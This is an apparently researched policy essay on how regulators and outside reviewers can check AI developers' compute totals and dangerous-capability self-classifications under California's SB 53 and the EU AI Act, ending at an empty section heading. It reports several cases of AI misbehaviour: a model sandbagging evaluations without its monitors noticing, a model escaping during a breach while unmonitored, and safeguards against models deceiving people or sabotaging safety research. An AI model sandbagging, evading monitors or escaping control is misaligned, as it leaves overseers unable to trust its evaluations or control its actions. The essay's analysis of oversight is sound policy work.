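Some of a developer's employees know how much compute a training run used without having to estimate it, because the engineers who scheduled the run have the logs and the finance department has the bill. If a company deliberately misreports a model's compute, a whistleblower is therefore the best source for outsiders.

SB 53 protects some of these people. Inside Global Tech's *California governor signs landmark AI safety legislation* (2025) explains that the law bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing an employee "responsible for managing critical safety risks" who reports a danger. An engineer who keeps 10,000 chips running, or an accountant who approves the invoices, may know the compute total without having that responsibility. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed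 who was eligible for protection. California's general whistleblower law still protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute, but the engineer would first have to work out that failing to treat a model as covered was a breach.

An employee would find it harder to report a company that made a defensible choice than one whose managers deleted a log. If she thinks the company should have included synthetic data in its compute total, for example, she has a disagreement about accounting, and few people would risk a well-paid job over that.

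Without regular reports of compute, California depends heavily on such people. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that the law drew on, described its approach as "trust but verify". Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, write that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to verify their claims. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues instead, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to press reports, tips from whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. On compute, at least, ARI has the better case, because the law doesn't require any developer to report its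 total compute to the state.

### An inspector who sees the records

An inspector could also check the developer's records. The inspector would read the training logs, compare them with the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, ask about large discrepancies, and publish whether total compute exceeded the threshold. This would require far less than a full safety review, and nobody would have to reveal the model's design.

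Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. One evaluator's experience shows how much of their findings the public might see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

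Losing the evidence matters a great deal for a judgement as open-ended as METR's, because another expert might have interpreted the evidence differently. It matters less for a compute total, because the public could more readily accept a one-line answer once the counting rules were settled. But Anthropic has chosen to invite evaluators, and a developer that wanted to hide a model above the threshold could choose not to invite any.

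In the EU, outside estimates could lead to an inspection even if the developer objected. The scientific panel can alert the Commission without proving that a model used more than 10^25 operations. Its estimate would only have to be good enough to justify asking the provider for documents. For example, the panel could send an alert if it estimated 2.4 × 10^25 operations, with a possible threefold error. The Commission can then demand the provider's documents and fine a provider that supplies incorrect ones.

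### Should compute remain the first filter?

The best argument for keeping the threshold is that it quickly rules out almost everyone. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, with chips like those in the example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $139 million. Nearly all universities, hospitals and start-ups can tell without a lawyer that they are below the threshold. A capability test would be a better guide to danger, but each developer would have to run it, and someone would have to decide which developers needed to.

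Outsiders can still tell that the very largest models cross the threshold. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big model, whose pretraining the company has postponed until January 2027, could take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations. That is 15 times California's threshold, so even a poor outside estimate would correctly place the model above it.

The argument against is that the amount of computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used models' test scores to estimate that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If that rate continued, another developer could match it after one year with 5 × 10^25 operations, below California's threshold, and after two years with about 8 × 10^24,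 below the EU's as well. Nesov's estimate of the latest improvements at Anthropic is lower, at about threefold. At threefold a year, the computation needed would fall to California's threshold after one year and below the EU's after about three.

The number of covered models therefore depends on two opposing trends. Developers at the frontier tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, so more of their models may cross a fixed compute threshold, while developers a year or two behind can reproduce an older model's abilities without crossing it. The number of covered models could rise every year even as the number of dangerous models outside the law rises faster.

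The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology can advise on changing the law's scope, but only the Legislature can change it. Regularly lowering the compute threshold would keep models with older abilities within the law, but it would also bring in more developers whose models are ordinary by then.

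Another objection is that pretraining compute no longer explains enough of what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws rest largely on the assumption that larger pretraining runs lead to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 show their models' text prediction still improving, which counts against Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits. The point about other methods has more support. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on a combined index of capability.

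Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning, which both thresholds can count. Neither threshold counts the operations a model uses when it answers. If a developer lets the same model reason ten times as long about each question, the model may solve harder problems, but its training total doesn't change.

These objections are much more damaging to a rule based on compute alone. In the EU, the Commission can designate an efficient model that stays below 10^25 operations if it learns of the model by other means. California has no such power yet. Recommendations that the state released on 18 November 2026 would make its compute threshold less important. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout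 training, development and deployment. A developer just under 10^26 operations would then have to meet at least the baseline standards, so it would gain less by staying below the threshold.

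## Who decides that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold?

The independent testing that California is considering would matter most for triggers based on what a model can do. A capability threshold might apply when a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or can break into well-defended computers on its own. Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold requires testing it, interpreting the results and comparing them with a written description of the danger. The leading AI companies do all of this themselves for their own models, under frameworks they wrote.

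### OpenAI's leaders have the final word

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A "High" model would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, so OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of route to severe harm and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

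OpenAI chooses the automated test scores that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold, then runs the tests. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide whether the model crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper investigation. The group doesn't have to follow the scores, because OpenAI's framework calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

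| Step | Who does it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model and report the results | OpenAI staff | The company chooses the tests and the scores that count as a warning |
| Recommend a classification and safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and the chair |
| Decide | The chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision |
| Test the model independently | Outside evaluators | Only if OpenAI thinks the case warrants it and finds it feasible |

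The chief executive can also decide without the advisory group. The framework expressly denies the group the power to "filibuster". As a modest check, employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and can report a suspected breach.

Outsiders test OpenAI's models, and for GPT-5 they examined, among other things, its skill at hacking and at working alone for long periods. But OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes such work as a supplement to the company's own evaluations, and no outsider has to agree with OpenAI's decision about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

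It is less clear who now runs the tests inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes. The framework gives that team no vote, so disbanding it would not change who formally decides. But the advisory group relies on reports, so its knowledge is limited by that of the people who write them.

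OpenAI has said it will rewrite the April 2025 framework, but it apparently had not published a replacement by early December 2026.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, left the final decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. The company now argues its case in long Risk Reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run in October 2025, assessed the danger of Claude models acting against human wishes. Anthropic published it with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

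Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's framework produces a label, whereas a Risk Report argues that the remaining risk is low. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who help choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the report but had not done so, the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

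Google DeepMind calls its triggers "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company looks for early signs that a model is approaching one of these levels and may consult outside experts, but its own governance bodies decide whether the response is adequate.

### When a company can't rule the danger out

Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, partly because attackers may have better tools or more patience than the testers. Even if a model fails all 20 of a set of independent hacking tasks, its true success rate on such tasks could be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, someone who used it against 50 similar targets could expect to break into about seven.

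A model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, could do this in evaluations without its monitors noticing. This makes a low score harder to trust, although testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the result isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted.

A company can handle this uncertainty by applying a threshold's safeguards whenever it can't rule out that the model has reached it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that the company wrote to meet its legal duties, describes OpenAI doing this even without direct evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. A company that does this will sometimes apply safeguards it didn't need, but it will miss fewer models that have crossed the threshold, and it won't have to wait for proof, which might be an attack.

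OpenAI's Astra is the most important example so far. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It tightened security and stopped any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later.

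A Critical model must be able, for example, to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems without human help. Astra scored perfectly on a public exploit-writing test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it compromised both. OpenAI had to judge whether this amounted to "many" systems, and it chose the stricter answer for a product it was about to sell. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes classify against its own interest.

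OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work continued. As long as OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, it could argue that the duty to halt had not begun. OpenAI chose when to make the formal finding, and by then it had also decided that its safeguards met the standard it had set.

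### GPT-5.3-Codex and two readings of one table

OpenAI had taken the same precaution for only one of the two abilities when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. OpenAI rated it High for cybersecurity anyway, the first model to receive that rating. The company delayed full access for developers who might automate the model at scale, and limited the most sensitive uses to vetted security professionals.

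Those measures guard against malicious customers. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against the model itself, which are meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute.

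OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinion of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before release.

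Both sides accepted the High rating. OpenAI argued that it did not need the disputed safeguards and did not claim to have applied them. Whether it needed them depends on how one reads three passages of the framework.

| Passage | How it helps the Midas Project | How it helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards listed for High cyber capability include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The line doesn't mention autonomy | It may answer only the risk described in the next column |
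| The risk column warns of models that could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | It may explain the safeguard without limiting it | It names autonomy as part of the danger |
| The entry on long-range autonomy requires a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High in any area | Read alone, it covers every High model | It appears under long-range autonomy, so it may cover only models that have it |

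The Midas Project has the better reading of the text. Other safeguards in the same list include explicit conditions, such as "for external deployment", so the drafters could easily have added one about autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, also described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. It was written before the dispute began, so its author had no stake in the outcome.

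OpenAI's reading makes more sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to escape human control. But the framework already allows for this, since one way it lists to meet the misalignment standard is to show that the model lacks the autonomy to cause severe harm. OpenAI might therefore have complied even on the Midas Project's reading, if it could show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

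On OpenAI's reading, the duty begins only once OpenAI finds long-range autonomy. On the other reading, OpenAI must show that the model lacks this autonomy before using it widely, or else add safeguards. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI treated doubt about hacking as a reason to apply safeguards, but not doubt about autonomy.

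The Midas Project's case also has a gap. The disputed line concerns large-scale use inside OpenAI, not release to the public, so an investigator would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model. They were probably using it very widely, since it is a coding model and OpenAI is a software company.

The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action appears to have become public since, so the dispute remains officially unresolved.

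The Hugging Face hack, which involved other OpenAI models, came five months later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This doesn't prove anything about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it is a clear case of a developer judging its own model and missing what it could do. OpenAI has since applied safeguards against misalignment to Astra, both internally and in the released product.

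### Why the wording became a legal question

Until January 2026, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond embarrassment. SB 53 now requires large developers in California to publish a framework and follow it, and forbids them from misleading the public about their compliance. Nolan reports that penalties could reach millions of dollars. A court might therefore have to interpret a table that OpenAI's staff wrote in April 2025, five months before the governor signed the law.

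Under SB 53, the developer writes the trigger, tests its own model and is the first to interpret the result. The law doesn't define a dangerous level of hacking skill or list the safeguards a model needs. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained that it requires little more of companies than choosing a voluntary plan, being honest about it and not breaking it. Even this low standard makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, because critics can check whether a company kept its commitment to use a named safeguard at a named threshold.

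OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how this could weaken the law. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, and it has been the company's official framework under SB 53 since then. Its second tier for cyber risk uses almost the same words as the High threshold in the older document, but it has no fixed list of safeguards for that tier and instead commits OpenAI to "appropriate" measures suited to the model. The Midas Project could not have based its February complaint on this text alone.

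OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing the new document, since California and the EU each require particular contents. The document also adds some commitments, including to justify in writing any decision to accept a systemic risk and to log material changes publicly within 30 days. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach, so a lawyer could argue that the older promises remain binding. Nobody seems to have tested that argument, and the company is rewriting the older document anyway.

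### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside reviewer can avoid some of these disputes by directly assessing how dangerous a model is, if the developer shares enough information. METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times, with more access than the public has. For a March 2026 review, it received an unredacted version of a report on sabotage risk and other non-public evidence (METR, 2026).

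In its next review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) published both the original review and an update that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR could not make Anthropic reclassify anything, but the company apparently agreed to revise its case.

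In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

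METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring. One lapse that thezvi lists from the report involved unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

If the risk is low mainly because the model's capabilities are limited, that conclusion may not hold for the next model. Capability tests also matter more in that case, because a company that underestimates a model's capabilities would underestimate its risk too. Reporting only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but would omit most of what a regulator needs to know.

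Redactions do less damage if the reviewer can tell readers whether they matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had to approve what METR disclosed, but METR stated that they had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report. Such a statement doesn't let readers check the evidence, but it would make it harder for a company to use confidentiality as an excuse to hide an awkward finding.

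Reviewers also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. The Associated Press reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. One said they had been told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, OpenAI employees now have a reason to hesitate before answering an outside reviewer's questions.

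### Would outside audits settle it?

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they were following their frameworks. Legislators removed the requirement before they passed the law in 2025. OpenAI's framework obliges the company to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If such audits had been in place in February 2026, an auditor could have checked whether the group's record, written before the release, already stated that misalignment safeguards applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI's account of its intent would be much more credible if it appeared in that record than if it first appeared after someone noticed the missing safeguards.

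An audit of this kind is narrower than METR's reviews. The auditor checks whether the company did what it promised, which an accountant or lawyer could often establish from records, but not whether the promise was any good. A developer that followed a weak framework would pass. METR's reviews are more useful but harder to do, and two competent reviewers might disagree. California would need both, because a compliance audit alone would reward the vagueness that SB 53 already encourages.

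In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that OpenAI wanted the law to go beyond reporting and require developers to monitor these models for serious incidents such as break-ins. It also asked for stronger security throughout development.

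This would fix a weakness if the duty applied to every frontier model in development, whatever its developer thought of its abilities. OpenAI left the escaped model unmonitored because it had misjudged its abilities, and a rule that didn't depend on that judgement would have covered the model anyway. OpenAI's new policy only partly achieves this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, but only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so someone at OpenAI still has to decide which models those are.

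OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that new rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller rivals. OpenAI had warned California in 2025 that young companies often can't absorb such costs, and it lobbied against SB 53. The objection is weaker while most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, but it would become serious if legislators extended the monitoring rule to all developers. Kimura accepted that the rules might give OpenAI an advantage and still be necessary.

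The bigger omission is an outside check on the developer. As Quiroz-Gutierrez describes the proposal, it covers monitoring and security, but it doesn't have anyone outside the company confirm that the monitors are switched on or that the company classified its models correctly. The independent testing in the state's November recommendations comes closer to providing that check.

OpenAI has since voluntarily arranged for outsiders to examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. The arrangement includes procedures for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. It also includes "cool off" periods, which could help to keep an assessor from going easy on a future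 employer. These are the right subjects for rules, especially after the dismissals. But OpenAI set up this pilot itself, and the pilot's stated purpose is to evaluate safeguards and alignment rather than to approve threshold decisions.

Outside assessors would also benefit if the company wrote down its argument before it knew the outcome. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI treats the full "safety case", a complete evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation, as a distant aim because each new model can behave in ways its makers didn't foresee. Even a modest version could record which thresholds the company considered, how it interpreted any unclear wording and what evidence would change its mind. An auditor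 could then compare that record with what the company did, instead of relying on a clarification the company published on launch day.

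## How many self-classifications must be audited for the check to work?

The number of self-classifications an authority must audit depends on whether it wants to find and correct individual missed cases, estimate how common they are, or deter developers from misclassifying. A few dozen files can be enough to show that missed cases exist, but a useful estimate takes hundreds. Deterrence depends on the fine and the auditor's skill as well as the number of files.

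### Finding one missed case

Suppose a share *p* of the classifications in a large register is wrong and an auditor picks *n* at random. The chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of picking at least one wrong one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5 per cent are wrong, an auditor who checks 59 files has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong one.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the files they open. An auditor who recognises only a share *r* of errors finds one with probability *pr* per file, and needs a larger sample. New York City's agency found one problem where state auditors found at least 17, so the last column of the table uses one in 17 as a pessimistic value of *r*.

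| Share of classifications that are wrong | Files needed if the auditor recognises every error | If the auditor recognises 80% | If the auditor recognises 1 in 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | 508 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 1,018 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 5,092 |

An authority with poor auditors would therefore do better to train them than to give them more files.

An audit that finds one missed case can still miss most of the others. If a register of 5,000 entries has 250 errors, a random sample of 59 will contain about three of them, leaving about 247 undetected. The share of errors found is roughly the share of entries sampled, so the auditor would have to open about 4,750 files to find 95 per cent of the errors. But if the three errors reveal a common misreading, the authority can search the register for similar entries or correct its guidance.

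If the auditor checks 59 files and finds no errors, the authority can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. In this register, that could still mean more than 200 missed cases.

### Estimating how many there are

To estimate the error rate, the auditor needs a random sample large enough to give a tolerable margin of error. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin is roughly

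1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If the auditor opens 200 files and finds 12 errors, the estimated error rate is 6 per cent, plus or minus about 3.3 percentage points. A register of 5,000 would then contain between 135 and 465 missed cases. Halving the margin would take four times as many files. A sample of 200 is enough to distinguish a register with 6 per cent errors from one with 20 per cent, but too small to show whether new guidance has cut the rate from 6 per cent to 5. Detecting that change would take thousands of files from before the guidance and thousands from after.

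The auditors' skill also affects this estimate. If they recognise 80 per cent of errors, the 12 they found imply about 15 in the sample, or 7.5 per cent. If they recognise only one in 17, they would have a 48 per cent chance of finding none in a sample that contained 12, and the authority might announce that its register contained no errors. The authority can guard against this by having a more experienced team re-read some of the same files, including ones that passed.

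Some apparent errors will be disagreements between competent people. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), three legally trained reviewers scored each of 120 invented extracts from technical documentation for compliance with one article of the AI Act, from 1 (very probably not compliant) to 5 (very probably compliant). One credit-scoring system received a 1 and two 5s. The reviewers were judging compliance rather than classification, but classification criteria such as "materially influence" leave similar room for argument. An audit with one reader per file would record some of these disputes as errors and miss others, depending on who read the file.

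### Making misclassification a bad bet

Deterrence works on providers whose files nobody opens. Take a provider that cares only about money and could save an amount *S* by wrongly declaring its system exempt. It does better to classify correctly if

audit rate × chance that the auditor recognises the error × fine ≥ *S*.

Suppose the saving is €200,000, the authority audits 5 per cent of entries and auditors recognise 80 per cent of errors. The provider then has a 4 per cent chance of being fined, so the fine must be at least €5 million to offset the saving. If auditors recognise only one error in 17, the fine must be at least €68 million.

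Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A €5 million fine is well within that cap. A €68 million fine is possible only for a company with a turnover above about €2.3 billion. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two figures. If the 40-person company that sells hiring software has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine is €180,000, which is less than it saved.

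The calculation leaves out some things that help the authority. A provider that loses its exemption must also pay for compliance. With that cost included, the small company would lose up to €380,000 if caught, so it would classify correctly if its chance of being caught were above about 53 per cent. An authority is unlikely to audit on that scale. Repeated audits help more. If a product stays on sale for five years and the authority audits a fresh sample of 5 per cent each year, the chance of detection rises from 4 per cent to about 18 per cent, and the necessary fine falls to about €1.1 million.

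A more serious weakness is that Article 80 imposes an immediate fine only if the provider misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk requirements. If an authority could prove that motive in one of every four errors it recognised, the €5 million fine would have to rise to €20 million. A provider that is confident its error will look honest risks only having to pay for compliance late, and on these numbers it will probably never pay. It would therefore gain by misclassifying its system at any audit rate below 100 per cent.

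Companies also worry about their reputation and about angering customers who lose a product, so the threat of an audit may work better than the formula implies. But neither fines nor bad publicity can deter a company that has sincerely misread the rule. For those companies, the authority needs to give clearer guidance and have a way to catch the mistake early.

### Which files should the auditor open?

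Choosing files at random wastes most of the auditor's time if missed cases cluster in products an official could have guessed. Suppose the authority has time to audit 300 of the 5,000 entries. It gives priority to 1,000 that look suspicious, perhaps because the provider's website mentions ranking. Of those 1,000 entries, 150 are wrong, compared with 100 of the other 4,000.

| How the authority spends 300 audits | Missed cases it can expect to find | What it learns about the other 4,000 entries |
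|---|---|---|
| All at random | 15 | A rough error rate |
| All from the suspicious group | 45 | Nothing |
| 200 suspicious, 100 from the rest | 32 or 33 | A rough error rate |

The mixed plan finds about 12 fewer errors than auditing only suspicious entries, but it lets the authority check whether its suspicions are accurate. An authority that audits only suspicious entries will find errors there, conclude that its suspicions were right, and keep missing errors in the entries it didn't suspect. Providers would also learn which words lead to an audit and stop using them.

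To estimate the total under the mixed plan, the authority has to choose at random within each group and weight the results by group size. Dividing 32 errors by 300 audits would give almost 11 per cent, more than twice the true rate of 5 per cent.

The plan also creates two levels of deterrence. A suspicious entry has a 20 per cent chance of being audited, so if auditors recognise 80 per cent of errors, a fine of €1.25 million is enough to offset the €200,000 saving. An entry that looks harmless has a 2.5 per cent chance, so the fine must be €10 million. If the authority dropped the random audits, a provider that could write a harmless-looking entry would face no audit and therefore no fine.

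### What tax audits suggest about people who don't declare

All these calculations start from a register, but the EU's register of claimed exemptions will omit any provider that never declared an exemption. Auditing every entry would not reveal those providers, so an authority also needs a list compiled by someone else.

Tax authorities have long had such lists, and a large experiment in Denmark shows how much difference they make. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves. This let the researchers measure how much people had evaded, whether an audit made them more honest the next year, and whether a threat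 alone did so.

Evasion was close to zero for income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority, and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income. They had no effect on income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion left to deter. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest mainly because people were unable to cheat, not because they were unwilling.

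The comparison with AI is limited because an employer knows a wage exactly, whereas a classification is partly a legal opinion, and because the Danish study covered individuals rather than companies with lawyers. But a third party could report the facts behind a classification even if it couldn't judge the classification. For example, a job board that sends applications to a hiring tool may know whether they come back ranked. Customers would be less reliable reporters, since the exemption saves them work too.

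An authority could also ask a random sample of employers which hiring products they pay for, then look up each product in the register. This would give it the names of any missing products, but an official would have to examine each one to tell whether it was lawfully left off or should have been registered.

The Danish design would also be worth copying. An authority could warn a random half of its registered providers by letter that audits are coming in the next year, then count how many in each half change their classification. This would measure deterrence directly for little more than the cost of the letters. A nervous provider might give up a valid exemption, so the authority should also read some of the changed files to check whether the original claims were wrong.

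### Questionnaires that refer doubtful cases

Each audit costs less if fewer errors reach the register. A questionnaire that settles easy cases and sends the rest to a person can help prevent errors. The US research exemption tool worked this way, flagging roughly 30 per cent of studies for possible closer review, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

Companies can already use many questionnaires to check their obligations under the AI Act, but few have that safeguard. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. None visibly checked whether a user's answers made sense before giving a legal conclusion. One asked about "real-time biometric identification" without mentioning that the relevant ban concerns police use in public places.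 Anyone who ticked the box was told the system was "prohibited". A company with a lawful private system therefore had to deny having one to continue, which teaches users to give false answers.

Only three of the 12 tools, including the European Commission's own, covered the duty to register. A provider that relied on one of the other nine could claim an exemption in good faith and never learn that it had to declare the exemption. Tao and colleagues also ran six invented systems through the eight questionnaire-based tools and found that, in the average report, about 65 per cent of sentences contained a hedging word such as "may". Some hedging is appropriate when the tool lacks a fact, but the reports often didn't distinguish missing facts from uncertainty in the law, so users wouldn't know what to find out next.

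Users can also game these tools by leaving out facts or trying again until they get a lower risk label. A regulator's version could record when each attempt was made and what the user answered. If a company first answered "yes" to ranking candidates, received "high-risk", and changed the answer to "no" four minutes later, an auditor would have good reason to review the classification. The log might also provide the evidence of motive required for an immediate fine under Article 80.

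### Written reasons, advance rulings and informants

A provider is quicker to audit if it writes down the reasons for its classification before launch. If reading an assessment takes one day and reconstructing an undocumented decision takes five, the same staff can audit five times as many products. Reasons recorded before launch are also more credible, though a company that plans to mislead an auditor can write misleading reasons by then too.

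Advance rulings help honest providers that can't tell whether their product meets the review trigger. A provider describes its product, an official classifies it, and the provider can rely on the answer as long as the description is true and the product doesn't change. The authority could publish the rulings without names, so that one answer could serve many companies. US device makers can already ask the FDA in advance for a decision on risk. But a provider that expects an unwelcome answer won't ask, and officials would have to answer quickly, or companies would launch without waiting. Advance rulings therefore reduce honest errors, but auditors still have to catch the rest.

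Employees can reveal cases that no sample would reach, including products missing from every list. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. In the earlier example, an audit had a 4 per cent chance of catching a misclassified system. If there is also an independent 6 per cent chance that an employee reports it and the authority acts, the total rises to almost 10 per cent, and the fine needed to deter the provider falls from €5 million to about €2 million. An employee may also have evidence, such as an email in which a manager explained why the company should call its ranking tool a database. But staff can report only what they recognise as wrong, so they won't report a misclassification if everyone in the company has misread the rule.

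### Can language models read the filings?

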